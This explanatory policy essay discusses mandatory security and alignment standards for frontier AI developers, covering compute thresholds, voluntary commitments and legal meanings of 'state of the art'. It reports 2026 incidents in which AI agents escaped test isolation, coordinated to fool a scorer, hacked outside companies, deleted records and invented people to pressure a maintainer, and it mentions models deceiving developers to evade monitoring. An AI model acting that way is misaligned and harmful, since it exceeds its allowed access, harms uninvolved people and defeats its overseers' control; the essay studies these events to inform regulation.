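# Mandatory Security and Alignment Standards for Companies Training Frontier AI Models

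## Frontier models, their developers and the meaning of a minimum standard

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Companies that train such models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are called frontier developers. The European Union and three US states have passed laws aimed at them, and the American laws mostly concern what a company must write down and publish. A stricter proposal would set a legal minimum standard for cybersecurity and alignment practices, where alignment means the degree to which a model's aims and behaviour match its developers' intentions and the intent of the law. Every frontier developer would have to meet the standard or face penalties.

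### How a developer makes and uses a model

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training. They start out close to random. During pretraining, the developer runs huge amounts of text, code and images through the model, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next piece of data a little better. Engineers measure this computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Third Way's *What are frontier AI models* likens the count to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that the training used about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days.

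The developer then trains the model further, using fine-tuning, which trains it on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Much of what users notice comes from these later stages, including the model's skill at long tasks and its tendency to refuse certain requests. The effects of all this training are stored in the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, with or without the developer's permission. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight", and nobody can recall it after that.

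During and after training, staff and outside evaluators test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether its safeguards hold when a determined user attacks them. In its own risk document, called a safety framework, the developer states which dangers it tests for and which safeguards it will apply. Some developers and regulators want the results gathered into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Belfield points out that nuclear power plants already need one. In a frontier AI audit, an outside party with access to non-public information checks the developer's claims and practices. A weakness of all such testing is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which makes its behaviour a less reliable guide to how it will behave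 in use.

Companies use a model internally before releasing it, often as an agent that writes code or runs experiments on their own machines. The risks begin with this internal use, if not earlier. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked outside systems in the summer of 2026, an unreleased model was partly responsible, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A rule that applied only after release would not yet have covered that model.

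When a developer releases a model, customers usually send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back, while the weights stay on those servers. This lets the developer watch for misuse, block requests or withdraw the model. Answering requests, called inference, also uses a great deal of computing power. Transformer reported an estimate that it made up 44% of OpenAI's total.

### Security and alignment

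Security fails when someone steals a finished model's weights or tampers with them, and alignment fails when the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal by Anthropic (2026), puts the two in separate clauses of its definition of a critical safety incident. One clause covers the unauthorised copying or malicious modification of weights. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke such deception.

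Each failure can undo the safeguards against the other. Suppose a developer has trained its model to refuse any help with making a pathogen, and also runs a filter on its servers that blocks such requests. A thief who copies the weights leaves the filter behind and can remove the refusals with some further training. Suppose instead that the weights are very well defended, but the model works inside the company as a programming agent with permission to edit the access-control code. If it starts to act against instructions, it is already past the defences and holds valid credentials. Anthropic argues in its proposal that safety in deployment counts for little if an outsider can take or secretly copy the weights. The threat from the model itself matters just as much when drafting a standard, because security practice developed around human attackers. The research organisation RAND, for instance,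 grades protection from SL1 to SL5 by the kind of attacker it can withstand, from amateurs up to the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

### What a minimum standard is

A mandatory minimum standard is a legal minimum of practice or performance that every covered developer must meet, with penalties for falling below it. A practice standard might require developers to encrypt model weights wherever they store them. A performance standard would require a result, such as defences that hold against a professional attack team for a set number of weeks. A developer that falls short of either kind breaks the law even if nobody has been harmed. Some drafts would tie the minimum to the state of the art, meaning the most advanced practice available at the time, though laws differ in how strictly they define the term.

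A voluntary pledge lacks the force of a mandatory standard because the company that made it can drop it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped safety promises in the past two years. The group campaigns for binding rules and so has an interest in saying this, but a promise that only its maker enforces is weak even if the maker acts in good faith. Pledges can also be less voluntary than they look. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to certain models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in inverted commas because developers were invited to take part under the threat of immediate export controls.

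Safety frameworks are closer to law than pledges are, at least in California and New York, where large developers must publish a framework and follow it. Each company still decides how strict its framework is. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that neither statute explicitly requires any specific test. California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, which gives developers an incentive to write lax or vague frameworks because exacting and precise ones are easier to breach.

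A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or report its safety practices, however good or bad they are. California's SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies the power to check. The paper defends this as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to rules that might turn out badly. However, a developer that truthfully reported weak safeguards would still have done most of what such a law requires. In mid-2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation concluded that no existing or proposed US law required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

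A licence requires a company to get permission before it acts, whereas a minimum standard lets it train and release models without prior approval and holds it responsible afterwards for any shortfall. Belfield outlines how a regulator could require approval before a large training run and again before release. A regulator can easily combine the two tools by making the licence depend on meeting the standard. A shutdown order is a binding order to stop training, running or offering a system, and an authority can issue one even where no licence was needed. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Americans for Responsible Innovation called the result a de facto licensing scheme, though no statute had created one.

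Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court decides whether the developer must compensate the victims. The prospect of paying damages may encourage care, but it does not specify which safeguards to install, and it is a weaker incentive where the damage would exceed what the company could pay. A standard need not replace liability. Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation both hold that compliance with a federal regime should not shield a developer from claims under state law.

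*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares a government-enforced cybersecurity standard with three softer arrangements: authorisation for firms that sell to the federal government, certification by an industry body, and self-regulation. It rates the enforced standard highest on security and likely compliance, but also as the heaviest burden on industry. These ratings are judgements based on seven existing US regimes and on interviews. A regime needs a capable lead body, stated requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. In the case studies, security gaps were more frequent where one of these was weak.

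### Which companies a rule would bind

Any such law needs a test for who counts as a frontier developer. Legislators have mostly avoided basing it on what a model can do because, as Belfield explains, people often learn of a capability only after training, or even after release, when someone may already have misused or stolen the model. Developers plan the amount of training computation in advance, however. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that this was the most suitable metric available, since it is quantifiable and correlates with capability and risk. They proposed using it to pick out models for further scrutiny rather than to decide how dangerous a model is.

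Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The developer may rebut the presumption, and the European Commission may designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. In the United States the usual threshold is 10²⁶, which first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had crossed it when the order was issued. California, New York and Illinois have all adopted the 10²⁶ threshold.

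The other tests are financial. California reserves its heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Anthropic's proposal combines a threshold of 10²⁵ operations with either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, bases its upper tiers on revenue and spending together (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). California's earlier bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, used a training cost of $100 million.

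Larkfield, an invented company, pretrains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10²⁵. The training costs $160 million. Larkfield earns $300 million a year, all from AI, and spends $1.4 billion a year on AI research. It sells in Europe and the United States.

| Test | Threshold | Result for Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations | Covered, unless it rebuts the presumption |
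| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Not covered |
| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10²⁵ operations, and over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion research spending | Covered, through its spending |
| FRONTIER Act, financial test for the "large" tier | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion spending | Met |
| Training cost alone, at SB 1047's figure | $100 million | Covered |

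If Larkfield then gives the same model another 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶. California's definition counts such later training, as the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page confirms, so Larkfield becomes a frontier developer there. It must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, but with revenue of only $300 million, it is still not required to have a safety framework. The model probably does not become suddenly more dangerous when it crosses the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides them at one point. Critics cited in Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* fear that companies will deliberately stay just below the threshold.

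They would have several ways to do it. Larkfield could train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation) and get much of the behaviour for perhaps a twentieth of the computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four other routes that Pistillo and Villalobos had identified: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of computation when the model answers (inference). None of the regimes it surveyed attached any duty to inference. New York's law at first covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 removed that language.

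Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, two years after a threshold is set at the frontier, new frontier models use 25 times as much computation. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ floating-point operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528 for 2030. The problem is more pressing for Europe's lower threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months and found that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

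David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, made the political version of this complaint in November 2026. He said a 10²⁵ cutoff is about a hundred times below today's leading models and would raise costs for smaller firms (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). This is a fair objection to a test based on computation alone, but it applies much less to the version Anthropic published in June, whose revenue and spending conditions would exempt a small firm whatever it trained. Raising the threshold would limit the growing number of covered models, but better training methods also reduce the computation needed to train a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower it.

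Spending and revenue thresholds also miss some developers. A group that starts from somebody else's open-weight model may build a formidable model while spending very little, and a laboratory funded by investors can train frontier models while earning almost nothing. Revenue thresholds also take effect late. If Larkfield's revenue rose from $300 million in one year to $900 million in the next, California would treat it as "large" only in the year after that. Still, a Carnegie Endowment essay (2025) argues that the main trigger should be a measure of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research or computing power. This makes good sense for a security standard, because careless handling of credentials or a disloyal employee endangers every model a company holds, including those that fall below any threshold for individual models.

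Whichever measure a standard uses, someone has to check the figures developers report. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that a developer could lower its reported total if the rules let it omit repeated computations and abandoned branches of a project. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime had an independent technical way to confirm reported training computation. California's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the state's definitions, and the statute directs it to prefer tests that outsiders can verify. Revenue is easier to verify because auditors already examine company accounts, but it doesn't measure what a model can do.

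## Should safety practices be compulsory?

The argument for making safety practices compulsory starts from the harm a frontier developer can do to people outside the company. It has five premises:

1. Failures of security or alignment at a frontier developer can cause severe harm.
2. Much of that harm falls on outsiders.
3. Competing developers therefore spend too little on preventing it.
4. Voluntary commitments do not make up the shortfall.
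5. A mandatory minimum standard would make up much of it, at an acceptable cost.

The conclusion that governments should impose such a standard depends on all five claims. Events in 2026 provided solid evidence for the claim about outsiders, but there is much less evidence for the claim about cost.

### How severe the harm could be

Mitch and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI, unlike nuclear or electric power, offers little precedent for a company's security lapse seriously damaging society. The claim that such a lapse could do so therefore rests on what models can do and on forecasts. In 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its newest model might help someone develop biological weapons, and Google tightened its security after judging that a Gemini model was close to being useful for damaging cyberattacks. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones,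 2026) reports that OpenAI classifies its Astra model's cybersecurity capability as "critical". It also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade above 10% and saying the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Many experts think fears of severe harm from AI are overblown. Meta's chief AI scientist called them "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023. Calling an AI product dangerous may also help a company sell it, because it implies that the product is powerful. But the premise requires only a credible possibility of severe harm, and legislators have acted on the risk of a catastrophe before. The US government required high-risk chemical plants to guard against theft and sabotage partly because more than 89 million people in the country live or work within two miles of one. Congress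 let the legal authority for those rules expire in 2023, so both sides can cite this precedent.

### Harm to outsiders: the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a set of hacking exercises, intending to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 then joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, sent two staff and a contractor to OpenAI for six days. They found that many of the agents had mistakenly been given unsolvable tasks, and that agents joined the attack despite recognising it was outside their assignment.

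OpenAI had a warning days earlier, when its agents caused an outage in an internal software service and the company discovered that they had compromised it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI patched the flaw by 6 July, believed it had fixed the problem and resumed training. Two days later the agents were communicating again by another route.

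OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). By September Anthropic had found four incidents. An outside partner had built the exercises and told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The people and organisations affected were these:

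- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, and stopped when it realised that they were real.
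- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* adds that the same testing partner, Irregular, made the same mistake with OpenAI models, which hacked a real target as a result.

The third group of incidents happened at a government laboratory, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July. In ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public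 software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI (2026) confirmed in October that the people targeted had no part in the evaluation and that no real-world harm had resulted, although it had earlier said that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

Developers reply that these were artificial conditions. The testers had switched off the filters applied to customers' requests, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Defense One (2026) that the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. Anthropic also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

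The reply is right about customers, but it does not cover developers' internal use of new models. Scale also matters, because if a model misbehaves in 1% of long tasks under test, a hundredfold reduction still leaves 100 incidents in every million tasks. The models' apparent belief that they were in a simulation does not fully excuse the behaviour either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI exercise and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed the same pattern less strongly.

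Some newer models take harmful actions less often than their predecessors, and others more often. In Anthropic's replication of its own worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and its successors about 30%. However, AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. All of this is good evidence about who gets hurt when a developer loses control of a model, but much weaker evidence about how badly they get hurt, since the known damage so far has been modest.

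### Why competing companies would spend too little

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section, can buy a safeguard for $40 million a year that would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 4% to 1%. The accident would do $2 billion of damage, of which $300 million would fall on Larkfield as repairs and lost customers and the rest on other people. The safeguard would reduce the total expected damage by $60 million a year, so it is worth buying when everyone's losses are counted. Whether Larkfield buys it depends on how much of the loss it would have to pay.

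| Who pays for the damage | Larkfield's loss in an accident | Yearly value of the safeguard to Larkfield | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield pays only its own losses | $300 million | $9 million | No |
| Courts make Larkfield pay for everything | $2 billion | $60 million | Yes |
| Courts order full payment, but Larkfield has only $900 million | $900 million | $27 million | No |

Competition makes this worse. If the safeguard also delays a release by six weeks, Larkfield must also count the customers it would lose to a rival that skipped the precaution. Mitch and colleagues likewise write that a developer has less reason to invest in security if it believes its peers are not investing. They cite former employees of frontier developers who said that fear of slowing down led to a lax approach to safety and security. Jones reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both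 OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in 2026 and said that neither was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Former employees may have grievances, and their accounts are little help in estimating the size of the shortfall.

Opponents of compulsory standards argue that market pressure already leads developers to adopt safety practices. Developers want to protect their intellectual property, they have money and skilled engineers, and customers will leave a company that looks careless. Miles Brundage, a writer on AI policy, lists other sources of pressure: insurers, investors, and companies and governments that set conditions on what they buy. Liability may add to this pressure, since California has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Companies also responded to the 2026 incidents. OpenAI let METR's investigators read over a thousand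 unredacted records of its agents' actions and reasoning. Anthropic widened its search to 481 million records, notified everyone affected and tightened its test environments.

But most of that effort came after the intrusions. A company's reputation suffers only from failures that people find out about, and Anthropic did not discover a January 2026 intrusion until August. Companies also have a stronger commercial interest in protecting their trade secrets than in protecting strangers. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage doubts that cyber insurance has been a great success, and he wants federal fines for breaking safety and security standards as well as several kinds of private pressure. Liability could in principle close the gap completely, as the second row of the table shows, but only where victims can identify the cause and the company can pay.

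### The record of voluntary commitments

The law would not need to require safety practices if developers kept firm promises to one another and to the public. As the previous section noted, Americans for Responsible Innovation accuses all three leading developers of backing away from their promises, and there are documented cases for each. The companies' explanations for these changes matter as much as the changes themselves.

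Anthropic published the first of the modern safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By spring 2025, a footnote in the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached, or came close to, a dangerous level of capability without adequate protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger openly and to press the US government for regulation. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, calls the footnote understandable given the competition but objects to leaving such a decision to the competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to stop training whenever it could not put adequate safeguards in place, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest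 protections would set the pace of development.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, and it must announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

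Google had committed to report publicly what its models can do, where they fail and which uses are appropriate. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that normally contains this information. Google said this was because the release was experimental, and it published a card some weeks later, after people had already been using the model.

Voluntary outside testing can lapse in the same way. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 around the start of September 2026 without giving it to AISI first, which Jones describes as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. American bodies did vet the model. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Jones identifies no published promise that Anthropic broke by bypassing AISI, and national politics may explain the decision better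 than carelessness. Still, the British government had come to rely on seeing these models early and had no power to require it.

Defenders of self-regulation can reasonably argue that companies need to revise their safety frameworks. Developers wrote them for a technology that nobody understood well, and a company that never revised its framework would be following rules written for weaker models. Some changes may also have removed tests that turned out to be useless. But Anthropic and OpenAI justified their clauses about rivals by what competitors might do, not by saying that the safeguards were unnecessary. A rule binding all the competitors would address that problem.

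Voluntary frameworks also differ between companies. According to Ayobami, Meta's framework in 2025 required mitigations only when a model had every capability needed to carry out a threat, while Anthropic or OpenAI might act when it had only some of them. The same model could therefore count as dangerous at one company and safe at another.

After a power failure in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the American electricity industry set up a body to write voluntary reliability standards. Some companies did not fully follow them, and the body asked Congress for legal powers. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. Mitch and colleagues, who recount this history, warn against copying such regimes wholesale. Utilities share a network, so one company's neglect can black out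 its neighbours, and they were not racing to invent a new product. The lesson that does carry over is that unenforced promises left gaps for decades, even though the companies had good reasons of their own to want reliability.

### Whether a legal minimum would help

A common rule changes the incentives for a company like Larkfield because its rivals must pay for the safeguard too. Mitch and colleagues add the condition that companies must trust the regulator to hold their peers to the same requirements. Their evidence that such regimes work is mixed, and they could not say which type produces the best security because there is little public data on how secure the regulated companies are.

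The 2026 incidents suggest that a requirement to isolate hacking exercises from the internet and check the isolation would have helped. Both steps are ordinary engineering, and Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off as intended. A law would need careful drafting, because a duty placed only on frontier developers might not have covered Anthropic's partner, which made the configuration error, or AISI, which is a public body. OpenAI's failed repair in July also shows that a company can meet a requirement on paper and still be wrong about its own systems.

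#### "The standards are premature"

Some opponents accept all the earlier premises but still think that legislators do not know enough to write the rules. Evidence from people who want more safety work supports this view. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal that its models could misbehave as seriously as they later did. The company calls preventing such behaviour "unsettled science" and says that building tests which represent a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem. In October 2026, AISI published a post on the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need and how it would work with industry to develop them, so some of those practices are not yet settled. Rules can also become outdated. An independent review found that the US government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years, and that some plants no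 longer found it relevant.

The objection that the science is unsettled is strong against detailed alignment rules but weak against basic containment and security requirements. A legislature could require what engineers already know how to do and leave the rest to a regulator with a duty to update its rules. Waiting for the science to settle also carries risk, because developers keep training models in the meantime.

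#### "The rules will entrench the largest companies"

In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of promoting rules that would crush the company's competitors. Miller argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing, and that a start-up of ten people could not staff a complex compliance programme. He also argues that restrictions on open-weight models would leave businesses little choice but to buy access from a company such as Anthropic. He compares this to makers of brand-name drugs designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. The practice he describes, in which a dominant company shapes regulation to protect incumbents, is called regulatory capture.

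The thresholds described in the previous section would nearly always exempt the start-up of ten people, so Larkfield is a better example. A safeguard costing $40 million a year would take 13% of its $300 million revenue, compared with 0.4% for a rival earning $10 billion. Regulators can scale requirements to a company's size, which Mitch and colleagues treat as a principle of good design. But if Larkfield's model is as dangerous as its rival's, a lighter rule for Larkfield would make it an easier target for thieves. Developers of open-weight models have a harder problem, because they cannot recall a model that later falls short.

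Regulatory capture can also make rules too lenient. Americans for Responsible Innovation fears this outcome and insists that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. Brundage would reduce this risk by having several independent bodies demand good practice, so that no single one is worth capturing.

#### "China will gain"

Mitch and colleagues describe the usual objection, that strict requirements could slow even well-funded American developers and give an advantage to foreign competitors, such as Chinese companies, that may not face similar rules. The American lead is short enough for this to matter. AISI found in 2026 that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most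 of 2025. A later joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading US models.

How much a standard would reduce the American lead in AI depends on whether it delayed releases or slowed research. If every American release came out two months later but research continued at the same speed, the lead would shrink by two months and then hold steady. If compliance slowed research, the lead would keep shrinking. Security requirements also protect the lead, since a rival that steals a model's weights catches up immediately.

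Safeguards can also push customers to foreign models. Defense One reports that when Hugging Face's engineers tried to use OpenAI's tools to understand the attack on their company, safeguards against misuse blocked them, so they used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A standard that required refusals without exempting verified defenders would lead to the same result across the industry.

### Disagreements about facts and about risk

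Better data would settle, or at least narrow, several of these disagreements. The unknowns include how often models attack outsiders during normal customer use, how much developers now spend on prevention, and how many weeks compliance would add to a release. Mitch and colleagues rate the expected burden as "steep" but do not estimate its cost, so legislators cannot judge from the rating whether the burden is worth bearing. A regulator with access to incident reports and company accounts could answer much of this within a few years.

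Other disagreements are about how much risk to accept on the public's behalf, and they would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Two legislators might agree that a standard would cost $5 billion a year and would cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, for an expected saving of $2 billion a year. One might vote against the standard because it costs more than it saves on average. The other might vote for it, for the same reason that homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

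Hubinger and the sceptics make different predictions about the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, and no available evidence can settle the question before legislators have to decide. In practice, legislators are choosing whether developers must show that a model is safe enough or regulators must have evidence of danger before they act. This choice hardly matters for basic containment, because the 2026 incidents have already supplied that evidence and the remedy is cheap. It matters a great deal for alignment, where nobody can yet prove either safety or danger with much confidence.

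## What "state of the art" could mean as a legal duty

A law that told frontier developers to use "state-of-the-art" safety practices would leave open how much they had to do. The phrase can refer to any of these:

- Custom: what most developers already do.
- The leader's practice: what the most careful developer does.
- Feasibility: what engineers could do with existing technology, even if no developer does it yet.
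- Scientific necessity: what science says is needed to prevent the harm, even if nobody can yet do it.

Each normally demands more than the one above it. With the same equipment, every developer in an industry could satisfy a law based on custom but break one based on feasibility. Courts and legislatures have used versions of all four, mostly for older technologies.

### A reactor, two tugs and a factory

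In 1972 German authorities granted the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in light of "existing scientific knowledge and technology". A lower court thought parliament should have written more concrete criteria. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act and distinguished three levels of technical standard.

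The lowest level refers to "generally recognized technical rules". An agency or court needs only to find out what most practising technicians think, but the standard lags behind the technology. The middle level, "state of the art", does not require general recognition or practical confirmation. It keeps up better with the technology, but judges have more trouble establishing the facts. The highest level adds scientific knowledge. Schmitz's *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* explains that the latest knowledge then counts even if nobody can yet put it into practice. Under a licensing law, the authority must therefore refuse the licence if science calls for a precaution that engineers cannot build. Even this level does not demand zero risk. The court accepted that nobody could rule out an accident with absolute certainty, but held that the worse the possible harm, the lower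 its probability must be.

The lowest of the three German levels, generally accepted rules, matches what is customary, and the highest matches what is scientifically necessary. The middle level, state of the art, covers both what the leading company does and what is feasible. Schmitz thinks a measure usually becomes state of the art when it is mature enough to be sold, and becomes a generally accepted rule as its use spreads.

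American courts had already rejected custom as a complete defence. In 1928 two tugs towing coal barges ran into a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Radio forecasts would have warned the crews, but the tugs had no working receivers, which few tug owners supplied at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tug owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Receivers were cheap and on sale, so this was a feasibility test that took account of cost. Because it was a negligence case, the ruling decided who paid for the loss and did not require every tug to carry a receiver.

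US pollution law comes closest to using the leader's practice as the standard. Under the Clean Water Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bases its limits on toxic discharges on the "best available technology economically achievable", and it may model them on a single outstanding plant. It publishes the limits, usually as quantities of pollutant, and factories may meet them by any method. The limits stay fixed until the agency revises them. For hazardous air pollutants, the Clean Air Act sets a less strict minimum for existing plants. They must at least match the average of the best-performing 12%, or of the best five in an industry with fewer than 30 plants.

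The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, attaches a weaker duty to the phrase. Article 32 requires organisations that handle personal data to provide security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the kind of processing. An organisation may therefore use an older method for harmless data. Schmitz argues that the state of the art does not depend on an organisation's own means, although high costs can justify falling short of it. By that reasoning, a struggling developer with a dangerous model could cite the cost, but it could not claim that a lower state of the art applied to small companies.

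### The definitions in the EU Code

The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also defines "state of the art" for AI, as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". "Best practice" covers the methods "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as those that "best assess and mitigate systemic risks at any given point in time". The chapter is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary means of complying with the EU AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

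Best practice in this sense is a form of custom, since a method that no developer accepts fails the definition however well it works. State of the art is stricter, but the definition does not specify how much stricter, so a regulator and a developer could each defend the reading that suited them. The duty approaches the highest German level if "the forefront of relevant research" includes a method that works only in a laboratory, but stays at the middle level if a method must first be usable on a full-sized model.

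The Code also uses "state of the art" for only some commitments. Developers commit to a state-of-the-art safety framework and to testing techniques that are at least state of the art. For cybersecurity, they commit to an "adequate" level of protection and to measures that achieve listed objectives. Under one recital, appropriate measures will often be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

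*Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, also gives an industry account of custom. It sets out to document "consensus approaches" such as encrypting stored weights and requiring two administrators for critical tasks. These are sensible precautions, but a law that adopted the industry's consensus as its standard would let the regulated companies decide their own duty. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that it would bind only about 5 to 15 developers. In a group that small, a handful of companies can keep custom from advancing by leaving their own practices unchanged.

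### Three developers under four rules

Suppose an industry has ten developers, and regulators measure weight security only by how long a thief already inside the network would need to copy the weights. The thief would need one day at Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, and one day at each of seven others. Hexham would take 20 days and Norquay, the leader, 100. Banks already use equipment that would delay the thief for 250 days, but no AI developer has bought it. Researchers estimate that the most capable state-backed intruders can stay hidden for 400 days, and nobody knows how to build a defence that lasts that long.

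| Meaning of "state of the art" | Time required | Larkfield (1 day) | Hexham (20 days) | Norquay (100 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | 1 day | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| The leader's practice | 100 days | Breach | Breach | Complies |
| Feasibility | 250 days | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Scientific necessity | 400 days | Breach | Breach | Breach |

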